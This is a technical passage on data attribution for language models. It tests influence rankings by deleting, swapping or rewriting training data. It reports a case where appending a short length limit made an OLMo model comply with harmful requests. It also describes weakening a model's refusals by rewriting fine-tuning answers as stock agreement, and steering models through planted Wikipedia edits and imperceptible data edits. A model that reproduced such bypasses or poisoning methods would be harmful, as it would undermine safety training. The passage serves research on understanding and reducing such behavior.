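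Replacing these documents, which made up 0.5–4.7% of the stretch, lowered accuracy on the selected facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always picks the most common answer for that type of fact. Replacing every document that mentions either entity reduced accuracy to the baseline, although this meant replacing 17–44% of the data. Accuracy on all other facts barely changed, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the drops.

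The model still learned many facts after the first intervention. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that it may have seen the two entities together before the stretch began, or combined several documents that each state only part of the fact. A document that mentions both entities also does not necessarily state the fact, and when they checked the matches, only a fraction could answer the question.

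Entity matching doesn't work for exam questions about general concepts, so for three multiple-choice tests they searched with BM25 and DPR, a retrieval method based on embeddings. They replaced the 1,000 best-matching documents for each question, which made up 3.5–21.3% of the stretch. The table shows accuracy on the selected questions, averaged over three runs. Always picking the most common answer would score 25–28%.

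| Model and test | Same data again | BM25's matches replaced | DPR's matches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

The baseline has to be a rerun, as in Yu and colleagues' removal test, because the researchers chose questions that the original model answered correctly. Repeating the same stretch of training with the same data in the same order lowered accuracy on those questions from 100% to 78–90%, so comparing the edited runs with the original checkpoint would have exaggerated every effect by 10 to 22 percentage points. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the variation between identical runs to the way training is spread across several GPUs.

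In exploratory runs, replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 changed very little, so the remaining accuracy probably doesn't come from documents just below the cutoff. Earlier training and documents that the search can't identify as relevant are more likely sources.

This test covers a short stretch early in training. A model that fails to learn a fact by step 2,000 may still learn it from other documents by step 20,000, and Nadkarni and colleagues didn't continue the runs to find out. Behavior rates are also harder to test this way, because a checkpoint from early pretraining can't answer questions as an assistant does. Measuring harmful advice would require finishing pretraining with both versions of the data, or at least putting both checkpoints through the same fine-tuning.

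They don't evaluate an influence ranking, but they point out that influence functions could select the documents. A researcher would then replace the top-ranked documents within the stretch and compare the result with that of replacing an equal number chosen at random.

### Fine-tuning the finished model on the selected documents

The substitute that needs the least access is to fine-tune the finished model on the selected documents and measure the behavior rate again. The finished model may already have learned from these documents, whereas top-only training starts from a checkpoint that hasn't seen them.

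The test requires at least three fine-tuned models: one trained on the top-ranked documents, one on an equal number of random documents, and one on low-scoring documents similar in topic and style to the top-ranked ones. All of them should train for the same number of steps.

Brazilek and colleagues present a fine-tuning experiment of this kind as confirmation of their rankings of Wikipedia texts. They used two attribution methods and tested one much more extensively than the other.

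TrackStar ranked 72 sections of Wikipedia articles for Llama 3.1 8B. Half were about animal welfare and came from the advocates' edits, and each was paired with a section on another subject from the same article. For 80 questions about animal welfare, the advocates' sections took 68% of the top five places. For 90 other questions about the same companies and people, they took 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. No one tested this ranking by changing the training data. TrackStar can also score text the model has never seen, so a high score doesn't show that the edits influenced Llama's pretraining.

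The other method, MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, traces influence through an entire training run. Suppose each document i has a weight wᵢ, equal to 1 in the actual run. With plain gradient descent, each step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θₜ)

where the sum covers the documents in that step's batch. The final weights, and therefore f, depend on every wᵢ. MAGIC saves the state of training at each step and works backwards to compute ∂f/∂wᵢ. Deleting a document changes its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted effect is −∂f/∂wᵢ. This avoids the assumption that training has reached a minimum, but the prediction is still a straight-line estimate for one particular order of the data.

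Brazilek and colleagues ran MAGIC on a new fine-tuning run of Llama 3.2 1B, one pass over the 236 texts mentioned earlier (118 from the advocates and 118 random Wikipedia passages). Their internal check found a perfect rank correlation in all ten runs, five seeds for each of two sets of questions. Each run compared only five subsets of left-out documents. They report a p-value below 10⁻²³ for each run, but a random ordering of five subsets is correct one time in 120. Ten correct orderings are still strong evidence that MAGIC predicts the effect of removing documents from this small fine-tuning run.

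They then trained one model only on the advocates' texts and another only on the random passages. On the advocates' texts, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was 11.9 for the original model, 8.4 for the model trained on those texts and 12.4 for the model trained on the random passages. On the random passages, it was 15.5 for the original model, 11.4 for the model trained on them and 16.1 for the model trained on the advocates' texts. The abstract describes the animal welfare text as held out, but according to the methods section, they tested each model on the same two sets of texts used for training. That section mentions no held-out portion.

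This experiment shows that models get better at predicting the kind of text they train on. It doesn't test either ranking, because each model trained on a whole category of text rather than on the highest-ranked documents. Training one model on the 59 advocacy texts that MAGIC ranked highest and another on the 59 it ranked lowest would test MAGIC's ranking. Brazilek and colleagues suggest a different control for future work, using animal welfare text by other writers to show whether the advocates' framing matters or only the topic.

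They also argue that the edits influence much larger models, only two to five times more weakly. Their calculation compares a pretraining set of 15 trillion tokens with one of about 1 trillion for the small model. But they measured the influence in a fine-tuning run where the edits made up half of the documents. Among 365 million web documents, 118 edits would be one document in three million, or about one in 340,000 if training weighted Wikipedia nine times more heavily, as their calculation assumes. They add that news reports and press releases strengthen the overall signal by repeating much of the same information. This repetition is a reason to expect little change from a removal test, because the model could learn the same things from those other sources.

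### Why late exposure is misleading

Documents added at the end of training usually have a larger effect than they had in the original run. With plain gradient descent, a document z that the model sees at step t changes f at the end of training, step T, by approximately

Δf ≈ −ηₜ ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁) ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)

Each factor in parentheses is one later training step, and Hₛ is the curvature of the loss at step s. In directions where the loss curves upwards, each step undoes part of the change. If each step undoes 0.1% of what remains, only 0.7% of the change is left after 5,000 steps. A researcher who adds the document at the end of training measures f without this decay.

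Fine-tuning also differs from pretraining in repetition and batch size. The model may have seen a document only once in pretraining, in a batch of 1,024. In fine-tuning with batches of four, the document has 256 times as much weight in each step that includes it, and ten passes through the data show it to the model ten times. The learning rate may be lower, but often not by enough to compensate. The original run also contained competing data, such as many texts with good medical advice alongside one with bad advice. A fine-tuning set of top-ranked documents may contain no good advice.

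A researcher can reduce these distortions by mixing the selected documents into ordinary training data at roughly their original frequency, or by training on ordinary data afterwards and measuring the behavior again. If the increase disappears after a few hundred steps of this further training, the documents can push the model towards the behavior, but the result is poor evidence that they originally caused it. Running both a removal test and a late fine-tuning test on a small model would show how large the distortion is in that setting.

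A null result doesn't prove that the documents had no effect in the original training run either. If the model already gives an answer with probability 0.99, one more exposure to a document can add at most 0.01, even if the model learned the answer from that document. The TrackStar researchers saw signs of this limit with the most common facts, for which their method retrieved fewer documents that state the fact. They suspect that the model learned these facts early in training, so the gradients had become small by the end. For the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top-ranked document was a recording notice for an Amsterdam orchestra.

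A document can also matter only in combination with others. Clarke and colleagues' experiments on diluted data showed that training on the harmful examples alone can miss an effect that appears when clean examples accompany them. Some documents may also have mattered early in training, by shaping what the model could learn later, and an extra exposure at the end can't reproduce that effect. If fine-tuning on the selected documents produces no change, and neither does a positive control, such as a set of documents planted in the original data to cause a known behavior, the test is too insensitive to support a conclusion about the selected documents.

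### Detecting planted examples instead of retraining

Some proxies avoid training on the selected documents altogether. The usual method is to plant examples that are known to be bad and count how many of them the ranking finds. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, call this the noise detection rate:

NDR = (planted examples among those selected for removal) / (all planted examples)

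Suppose 200 of 1,000 training examples have wrong labels, and a ranking selects 300 examples for removal. If those 300 include 150 of the wrong labels, the NDR is 75%, compared with an average of 30% for a random selection. Removing them lowers the share of wrong labels in the data from 20% to about 7%.

To test whether NDR predicts accuracy after retraining, Vitel and Chhabra added errors to eight language-understanding datasets, removed the 30% of examples ranked most harmful to the task, and retrained with ten seeds. They repeated this with different attribution methods and model layers. When they averaged influence scores across layers and validation examples, the rank correlation between NDR and accuracy after retraining was 0.4–0.7, depending on the model and method. For Mistral 7B, a voting scheme that limits the effect of extreme scores raised the correlation to 0.8–0.9 for four of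 the five attribution methods, but it was only 0.4 for the fifth, gradient cosine. With the same voting scheme on Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation ranged from 0.2 to 0.6.

With Llama 3.2 1B, a good detection rate also didn't guarantee a useful ranking. Removing examples by influence ranking never beat removing a random 30%, even when it removed a large share of the wrong labels. Many of the wrong labels it missed were ranked among the examples that supposedly helped the model most. With RoBERTa-Large on one of the datasets, removing all the wrong labels sometimes led to lower accuracy than removing examples by an influence ranking that left some of them in.

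Another proxy, the cancellation effect, did worse. It measures how much the gradients of different examples cancel out within a layer, and earlier research had used it to choose layers for computing influence scores. Its correlation with accuracy after retraining was between −0.4 and 0.3 and in many cases wasn't statistically significant.

Wrong labels are easier to define than the documents behind a behavior rate, and WildGuard's results on bad advice have shown that finding bad examples is different from finding the ones that affect a model's behavior. A researcher who wants to use a detection rate should first retrain a few models, with the same architecture, attribution method and behavior, to check whether rankings with higher detection rates change the behavior more.

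## Changing the selected documents instead of deleting them

A researcher can also keep the top-ranked documents and change the behavior they demonstrate. In supervised fine-tuning data, this usually means keeping the prompt and replacing the answer. In preference data, swapping the accepted and rejected answers is enough, because each pair already contains both. One would expect these edits to change the behavior rate more than deletion does, because they replace the original signal with the opposite one instead of only removing it.

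The influence score gives a rough estimate of how much more. Replacing a document z with an edited version z̃ amounts to deleting z and adding z̃ with the same weight, 1/N, so

Δf ≈ [I(z̃) − I(z)] / N

In the earlier example, deleting a document with a score of 40 among 1,000 should lower f by 0.04. If the edited version has a score of −40, replacing the document should lower f by 0.08. But a ranking by I(z) contains no information about I(z̃), the score of the edited version. Editing a document may therefore change f substantially even if its original score is near zero and deleting it should barely change f.

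Editing also keeps the number of documents the same, so every arm trains for the same number of steps. The researcher doesn't have to correct for shorter training, as they would in a removal test.

For a preference pair, the effect of a swap follows from the DPO loss. Let m be how much more the model favors the accepted answer over the rejected one, in log-probability, than it did before DPO. The loss on the pair is −log σ(βm), where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The gradients before and after a swap are

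original pair: −β σ(−βm) ∇m

swapped pair: +β σ(βm) ∇m

At the start of DPO, m is 0 and both values of σ are ½, so the two gradients are exact opposites. Deleting the pair changes its contribution from −(β/2)∇m to zero, and swapping it changes the contribution by twice as much. If the model goes on to favor the originally accepted answer, m becomes positive and the swapped pair's gradient grows. A swap should therefore lower a behavior rate at least twice as much as a deletion, until the rate gets close to zero.

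### Swapping the answers in preference pairs

Xiao and Aranguri tested both interventions on a behavior they had traced in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with harmful requests that ended in a harmless formatting instruction. It refused every time when asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied in 95 of 100 answers when the user added "(no more than 50 words)".

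They measured the harmful rate by sampling 100 answers to each of their 120 test prompts. GPT-5-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and answers scoring above 50 counted as harmful. A human annotator agreed with GPT-5-mini on 90.6% of 500 answers. The harmful rate was close to zero before DPO and 7.6% after it.

To build their activation ranking, they first looked for prompts that isolate the behavior. Out of 8,000 generated requests, they kept the 150 for which only the DPO model, and only with the formatting instruction, gave any harmful answers. Let ā(x, y) be the average activations in layer 20 of the pre-DPO model as it reads answer y to prompt x. In formulas, the ranking introduced earlier uses

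v = (1/150) Σᵢ [ā(xᵢ, harmful answer) − ā(xᵢ, refusal)] and d = ā(x, accepted) − ā(x, rejected)

and sorts the 378,341 preference pairs by the cosine similarity d·v / (‖d‖ ‖v‖).

Before using v, they checked that it captured the behavior by adding it to the pre-DPO model's activations. This raised the harmful rate from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction but barely changed it on the same requests without one.

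The top-ranked pairs were mostly harmful or crude requests where the accepted answer complied and the rejected answer refused. In one, the user wanted a medieval-sounding insult for someone called Tobi, and the accepted answer compared him unfavorably to a turnip. These labels were produced automatically. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The answer with the best grade was labeled accepted, and a random other answer was labeled rejected. GPT-4o can evidently grade an insult that follows the instructions higher than a refusal.

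Xiao and Aranguri deleted or swapped the top 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 pairs and reran all of DPO from the SFT checkpoint each time. They did the same with random pairs, with pairs ranked by a version of LESS adapted to DPO, and with pairs ranked by a language-model judge on how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. The table shows the harmful rate after retraining, which was 7.6% with the original data.

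| Pairs chosen by | Deleted: 3,000 | Deleted: 12,000 | Deleted: 30,000 | Swapped: 3,000 | Swapped: 12,000 | Swapped: 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Activation difference | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 6.4% | 6.3% | 1.7% |
| LESS | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 6.7% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Language-model judge | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 3.7% |

Deleting the top 30,000 pairs in the activation ranking, 7.9% of the data, lowered the harmful rate by 63%, and swapping them instead lowered it by 78%. The deletion result is good evidence that the ranking is informative, because deleting 30,000 random pairs barely changed the rate.

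The swapping result is harder to interpret because swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, to 5.0%. This drop was almost half as large as the one from swapping with the activation ranking. Compared with random pairs given the same intervention, the ranking lowered the rate by 3.8 points with deletion and 3.3 points with swapping. Swapping therefore looks better than deletion mainly because swapping any pairs reduces the behavior.

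A likely reason is that random swaps undo part of what DPO taught the model in general. The pre-DPO model gave almost no harmful answers, solved 54% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems and refused 14% of the safe requests in XSTest. DPO raised the GSM8K score to 72.5% and cut refusals of safe requests to 6.8%. With 30,000 random pairs swapped, the GSM8K score fell to 68.5% and these refusals rose to 10.8%, so all three measures moved partway back to their pre-DPO values.

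Swapping the activation ranking's top 30,000 pairs had about the same side effects (68.2% on GSM8K and 11.2% refusals of safe requests), so these come from swapping, not from the choice of pairs. Deleting those pairs left GSM8K at 72.9% and raised refusals of safe requests to 9.2%, compared with 8.8% for deleting random pairs. These refusal rates have standard errors of nearly 2 points.

At smaller budgets, swapping fell far short of twice the effect of deletion. Deleting the top 12,000 pairs in the activation ranking lowered the harmful rate to 3.3%, while swapping the same pairs left it at 6.3%, worse than swapping 12,000 random pairs. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that a minimum number of correctly labeled pairs is needed to overcome the noise in the data, but this doesn't explain why swapping did worse than deletion, because both remove the mislabeled pairs. Training noise may be part of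 the answer, since they report only one retrained model per cell.

Random deletion should hardly affect the rate, so the spread between the baseline and the three random deletions in the table gives a rough idea of that noise. Their rates range from 6.7% to 8.2%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. A drop from 7.6% to 2.9% is far larger than that, but the difference between 3.1% for LESS and 3.3% for the activation ranking is smaller than the standard deviation.

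The published 95% intervals, about ±0.4 points, are too narrow to rely on for such comparisons. Even 12,000 independent answers at a rate of 7.6% would give ±0.5, and answers to the same prompt are far from independent here. Xiao and Aranguri describe the intervals as resampled over prompts, but the width of the intervals suggests that they reflect only the sampling of answers.

The best ranking depends on how many documents are deleted. The judge did best with 3,000 deletions, LESS with 12,000, and the activation ranking only with 30,000. LESS got worse between 12,000 and 30,000 deletions. Xiao and Aranguri suspect that gradient similarity becomes noisy further down the list, while activation similarity continues to reflect meaning. Their headline comparison uses 30,000 deletions, the largest number, where their own method does best. Its cost advantage over LESS is clearer, and the judge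 cost even more than LESS, at about $500. These costs exclude retraining.

They also tried a coarser intervention, deleting every pair that contained an answer from the four source models most over-represented in the top 3,000 pairs. To find these models, they calculated the share of each of the 20 source models' accepted answers that appeared in the top 3,000. This share was 1.9% for one InternLM model, compared with 0.8% across the dataset. After the deletion, the harmful rate fell to 2.3% using the activation ranking, and to 1.2% using a variant that compares each pair with the 150 vectors separately and takes the highest similarity.

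This was the largest reduction in the study, but it has no random control. The four models whose pairs were deleted for the 1.2% result wrote the accepted answers in 92,622 pairs, about a quarter of the dataset, and the deletion also covered pairs in which they wrote the rejected answer. The judge picked four other source models from the activation ranking, and deleting their pairs still brought the rate down to 3.0%. Deleting the pairs of four randomly chosen models would show whether removing any four models' pairs produces much of the reduction.

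Few outsiders could run this kind of experiment on other models, since it requires the preference data and the checkpoint before DPO. Ai2, which develops OLMo, publishes both. Goodfire, the company that published Xiao and Aranguri's study, later worked on predicting which behaviors preference training will strengthen or suppress, according to Ai2.

### Replacing the answers in fine-tuning data

Supervised fine-tuning examples have only one answer each, so someone has to write a replacement. Luo and colleagues did this for abstention and compared it with deleting and upweighting the same examples. They used four models (OLMo 2 1B, Qwen3.5 2B, Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2 7B) and 64,000 examples from OLMo 2's fine-tuning mixture. For each model, they ranked the examples with EK-FAC and took the top 1,600 (2.5%) and the bottom 1,600.

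One top-ranked example pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from *Alice in Wonderland* with a refusal because she is fictional. A bottom-ranked one pairs a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know" with a confident comparison. According to the scores, the first promotes abstention and the second works against it.

They applied four interventions to each set and retrained from the base model:

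- deleting the examples;
- doubling their weight in the loss;
- replacing each answer with one of 80 stock sentences that decline to answer;
- replacing each answer with one of 20 stock sentences that agree to help, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request."

They drew several random sets as controls. They evaluated the models on 1,800 prompts from a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions, and a language-model judge decided whether each answer was an abstention. Their main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

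Deleting or upweighting top-ranked examples had inconsistent effects that did not reliably exceed the effects of doing the same to random examples. For instance, deleting top-ranked examples should make a model abstain less, but sometimes made it abstain more. Selecting 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600 didn't produce a consistent trend either.

Rewriting had much larger effects in the intended direction, and these effects grew with the number of examples. The table shows abstention recall after replacing the answers with stock abstentions.

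| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting random examples raised recall by at most 5.5 points, while rewriting examples from the more effective end of the ranking raised it by 14 to 21 points. The ranking therefore identified examples that matter for rewriting, even though deleting them had little effect.

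On three of the four models, rewriting the bottom-ranked examples worked better than rewriting the top-ranked ones. The formula at the start of this section suggests why. The top-ranked examples already promote abstention, so I(z) is high and replacing the answer gains less. Rewriting a bottom-ranked example removes a signal against abstention and adds one for it. Luo and colleagues confirmed part of this explanation by scoring the rewritten examples with the original model's gradients and curvature. All the scores rose, and those of the bottom-ranked examples rose most, from negative to positive.

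Gemma is the exception, possibly because its ranking differs from the others. Between 12% and 15% of its bottom-ranked examples are among another model's top-ranked ones, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. Luo and colleagues note that this overlap alone doesn't establish the cause.

Both ends of the ranking contain many prompts related to unanswerable questions. Luo and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations, using separate data, to distinguish answerable from unanswerable prompts. Examples at both ends scored well above average on this probe. Since all the new answers come from the same pool of sentences, a rewritten example's ranking score depends mainly on its prompt. The ranking may therefore work for rewriting largely because it finds relevant prompts, and the sign of the score may matter less. Consistent with this, when the new answers were abstentions, ranking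 OLMo 2 1B's examples by the absolute value of their scores worked about as well as ranking them by the signed scores.

However, relevance alone was not enough. Luo and colleagues also rewrote the examples with the highest probe scores. Replacing the answers with stock agreement reduced the model's abstentions about as much as with the influence ranking, but replacing them with abstentions had little effect, probably because many of these examples already contained one. Selecting examples by TRAK, gradient similarity, gradient size or training loss also worked less well than selecting them by influence scores.

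Rewriting the bottom-ranked examples raised recall on OLMo 2 7B but lowered precision, the share of abstentions that occur on unanswerable questions, from 77% to 68%. For every 100 unanswerable questions, the model correctly abstained on about 16 more, but it also wrongly abstained on about 16 more answerable ones, so accuracy stayed at 70%. Luo and colleagues point out that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, improved over random rewriting on all four models. But F1 doesn't count correct answers, so a model can also raise its F1 just by abstaining more often.

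The change was at least partly specific to the target. The largest gains came on questions with no known answer and questions with a false premise, the two kinds that f mostly contained. On questions that lack necessary context, rewriting influence-selected examples often did worse than rewriting random ones, which suggests the model had not simply learned to decline everything. On OLMo 2 1B, GSM8K accuracy fell from 38.7% to about 36%, but rewriting random examples had the same effect.

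Luo and colleagues also used OLMo 2 1B's ranking to choose examples for the other three models. Rewriting these examples generally had a much larger effect than rewriting random ones, but sometimes a smaller effect than rewriting examples chosen by the model's own ranking. Rankings may transfer between models better for rewriting than for removal, because finding relevant prompts depends less on the details of a particular model.

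### Rewriting random examples can do most of the work

Abstention is a favorable case because rewriting random examples had little effect on it. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 7B with refusal of harmful requests, building f from 300 harmful prompts. They used 100 stock refusals that mention safety and the same 20 sentences of agreement. The table gives the average score on five harmful-prompt tests (WildJailbreak, Do-Anything-Now, TrustLLM, WildGuardTest and HarmBench) and separate scores for WildJailbreak and XSTest. Higher scores are better.

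| Intervention | Examples | Average of five tests | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.5% | 79.2% | 51.6% |
| Refusals written in | Top-ranked | 84.9% | 88.0% | 25.2% |
| | Bottom-ranked | 81.8% | 83.1% | 36.8% |
| | Random | 79.7% | 79.5% | 50.4% |
| Agreement written in | Top-ranked | 45.5% | 33.4% | 25.2% |
| | Bottom-ranked | 54.9% | 47.1% | 42.0% |
| | Random | 54.9% | 34.6% | 44.4% |
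| Weight doubled | Top-ranked | 78.6% | 77.9% | 53.6% |
| | Bottom-ranked | 80.0% | 78.4% | 54.4% |
| | Random | 79.9% | 79.3% | 52.4% |
| Deleted | Top-ranked | 79.2% | 78.4% | 47.2% |
| | Bottom-ranked | 79.8% | 78.4% | 51.6% |
| | Random | 77.2% | 76.3% | 60.0% |

Deletion and upweighting again moved the average by only a few points. Deleting random examples changed it the most, lowering it by 3.3 points, more than deleting either end of the ranking did.

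Rewriting the top-ranked examples to agree to the request lowered the average safety score by 35 points, but rewriting random examples the same way lowered it by 26. Most of the loss therefore had nothing to do with the ranking, and reporting only the 35-point drop would have overstated the ranking's effect. On average, random examples did as much damage as bottom-ranked ones. They did nearly as much as top-ranked ones on WildJailbreak and more than either on Do-Anything-Now, where the score was 52% for random, 57% for top-ranked and 55% for bottom-ranked examples. About 1,600 examples that agree to any request seem to be enough to weaken a model's refusals, wherever they are in the data.

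The ranking did help when Luo and colleagues wrote refusals into the selected examples. Changing the top-ranked examples this way raised the average by about 4 points, while changing random examples had no benefit. But the XSTest score dropped by half, from 51.6% to 25.2%, which is a large loss for a small gain in safety. Luo and colleagues interpret the drop as a substantial risk of refusing harmless requests, and they suspect that their harmful prompts were too broad a target.

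The XSTest figures need some caution because the score also fell, to 25.2%, when the top-ranked examples taught agreement, which should have made the model refuse less. Over-refusal therefore can't be the only thing that lowers the score in this setup. Another test uses harmless prompts that look like attempts to get around a model's safety training. Its score rose from 64% to 76% when the examples taught refusal and fell to 29% when they taught agreement. This pattern would make sense if the score counted refusals, in which case the rise would be another drawback of teaching refusal.

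### What a successful rewrite is evidence for

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting an answer changes the document's gradient, so it is not a larger version of the small reweighting that an influence score describes. Their rewriting results show that the selected examples are good places to intervene, but not that the predicted effect of removing them was right. The deletion results give little support for that prediction.

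Rewriting training examples doesn't by itself show where a behavior came from. If 1,600 examples are rewritten as abstentions, the model could abstain more often even if the original answers had no effect on abstention, because the new answers teach the behavior themselves. Comparing with rewritten random examples shows whether the choice of examples matters for the edit, but not whether the original versions affected the behavior.

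The weak effects of deletion don't prove the scores wrong. If each original example had only a small effect on abstention, deleting 1,600 of them would change recall too little to distinguish from noise with one training run per condition. Effects in the wrong direction are also expected when the true effect is smaller than the noise.

A neutral edit comes closer to testing the cause. The researcher keeps the prompt and replaces the answer with an ordinary one that neither shows the behavior nor deliberately teaches the opposite. For bad career advice, this would be sound advice of similar length on the same question. This keeps the topic, the number of documents and the number of training steps the same, and changes only the part that supposedly drives the behavior. Even sound advice teaches the model something, so random examples need the same edit for comparison. When the behavior is a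 surface habit, the edit can be mechanical, such as stripping bold formatting, which Rosser and Lee couldn't reduce much by filtering.

Stock sentences are less suitable for this purpose. They are much shorter than most answers and repeat across the dataset, so a model may learn the sentence itself as well as the behavior. Luo and colleagues used a varied pool to avoid dependence on a single phrase. They consider their approach most natural for behaviors with an obvious opposite, such as abstention or refusal. It isn't clear what to write into a document to counteract a tendency to give overconfident advice, for example.

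### Small edits computed from the scores

Luo and colleagues were not the first to use influence scores to decide which documents to change. They cite earlier work that relabeled training examples for classifiers in this way. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, went a step further and used the scores to work out the edit as well. If an edit changes z by a small amount δ, the difference between the two scores becomes a derivative:

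Δf ≈ (1/N) ∇_z I(z) · δ

Their method finds the small edit δ that raises f the most, applies it to the 100 most influential training examples and retrains. This tests the influence formula more directly than using a stock answer does, because the formula specifies the edit and a random change of the same size can serve as a control.

Changing the selected training examples worked well on images. Rosser and colleagues trained a small classifier on 45,000 photographs in ten categories and tried to make it misclassify a chosen photograph, for example a car as a ship. They edited 100 training images, making changes too small to see. The probability of the target category rose in all 2,000 experiments, and that category became the classifier's top choice in 37% of cases, up from 10%. Random noise of the same size had far less effect. However, they retrained for only the last of ten epochs, which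 probably exaggerates the effects.

Language models were more resistant. Rosser and colleagues trained a small transformer to encrypt text by shifting each letter a given number of places, and then tried to make it use a different shift from the one in the prompt. They added the edits to the model's internal representation of the words, which someone editing real text couldn't do. In one example, the log-probability of the target shift rose by 2.24 relative to the correct one, but the correct shift had started so far ahead that it was still more probable. In experiments they describe as preliminary, the edits changed some of the words predicted by a language model trained on short stories. In their transformer experiments, the edits mostly strengthened behavior that the model already showed to some extent.

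## Predicting the effect of removing many documents at once

The simplest way to predict the result of removing many documents together is to add up their influence scores. For a set R of removed documents, the first-order group prediction is

Δf ≈ −(1/N) Σ_{z∈R} I(z)

With N = 1,000 and twenty documents that each score 40, removing all twenty should lower f by 20 × 40/1,000 = 0.8. Anyone who deletes the top-ranked documents and expects the largest possible effect is assuming that individual effects add up in this way.

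The sum assumes that the slope of f stays the same until the weights of the removed documents reach zero. The error from this assumption is easiest to see in a model with one parameter.

### Estimating a mean

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and predicts θ for each of 100 data points. With the loss ½(x − θ)², training sets θ to the mean of the points. If f is θ, each point's influence score is x − θ, its signed distance from the mean.

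Suppose 100 points have a mean of 50, and we remove 20 that average 60. Their scores average 60 − 50 = 10, so the first-order prediction is that the mean drops by 20 × 10/100 = 2. The remaining 80 points add up to 5,000 − 1,200 = 3,800, so their mean is 47.5 and the true drop is 2.5, which is 1.25 times the prediction. In general, removing k of the 100 points changes the mean by 100/(100 − k) times the predicted amount. The true change is about 1% larger than predicted for one point and double the prediction for 50 points.

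The prediction is too small because the removed points also helped hold the estimate in place. With only 80 points left, the same push moves the estimate further. The error does little harm here because the predicted direction is right and the true effect is 1.25 times the predicted effect for every set of 20 points. The set with the largest predicted effect therefore also has the largest true effect.

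The formula used earlier to explain why removing bottom-ranked documents raises the behavior rate also increases the weight of the remaining documents, and it gives exactly 2.5 in this example. It is a better default than the plain sum, but it can't correct for differences in how strongly documents constrain the model.

### The Newton step

The standard correction recomputes the curvature without the removed set. At the minimum of the full training loss, the gradients of all N documents add up to zero. Once the documents in R are gone, the gradients of the remaining ones add up to −Σ∇ℓ(z) over R, so the weights move. A Newton step approximates the remaining loss with a quadratic function and jumps to its lowest point:

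Δθ ≈ (1/N) (H − H_R)⁻¹ Σ_{z∈R} ∇ℓ(z), with H_R = (1/N) Σ_{z∈R} ∇²ℓ(z)

The first-order prediction is the same except that it uses H⁻¹ instead of (H − H_R)⁻¹. In the example of the mean, H is 1 and H_R is 0.2, so the Newton step multiplies the first-order prediction by 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, which makes it exact. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that the Newton step is exact for any quadratic loss, because its error depends only on third and higher derivatives.

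The correction matters most when the removed documents supplied most of the loss's curvature in some direction in weight space. The remaining loss is then almost flat in that direction, and the weights can move far along it. For example, if the 20 removed documents are the only ones that mention a certain drug, little in the remaining data constrains the model's answers about that drug.

The Newton step takes more computation because each set needs its own inverse, whereas the first-order prediction uses the same H⁻¹ for every document. A removal test with four or five budgets would require re-estimating the EK-FAC factors on each set of kept documents, which takes a few extra passes through the data. Like the influence score, the Newton step assumes that training reached a minimum.

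### Redundant documents

The error can be far larger than 25% when many documents teach the same thing. Suppose m documents each teach a model the same harmful habit, and the behavior rate is 1 − e^(−m/20). With m = 100, the rate is 99.3%, and the first few documents raised it far more than the last few. The slope at m = 100 is e^(−5)/20, so each document appears to contribute only 0.034 percentage points. Adding up these contributions predicts a drop of 3.4 points, but removing all 100 documents lowers the rate by 99.3 points, to zero.

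| Redundant documents removed | True drop (points) | Sum of scores | Sum on the log-odds scale, converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| 80 | 36.1 | 2.7 | 26.9 |
| 100 | 99.3 | 3.4 | 50.3 |

The last column uses the log-odds of the rate, log[r/(1 − r)], as f. As documents are added, a rate near 100% levels off because it can't go any higher, but its log-odds keep rising steadily. To use this scale, a researcher divides each document's predicted effect on the rate by r(1 − r), sums the results, subtracts the sum from the current log-odds and converts the answer back into a rate. In this example, the prediction is nearly exact up to 50 documents and much closer than the plain sum after that. The benefit depends on the shape of the curve, which is unknown for a real behavior, but the calculation takes no extra compute.

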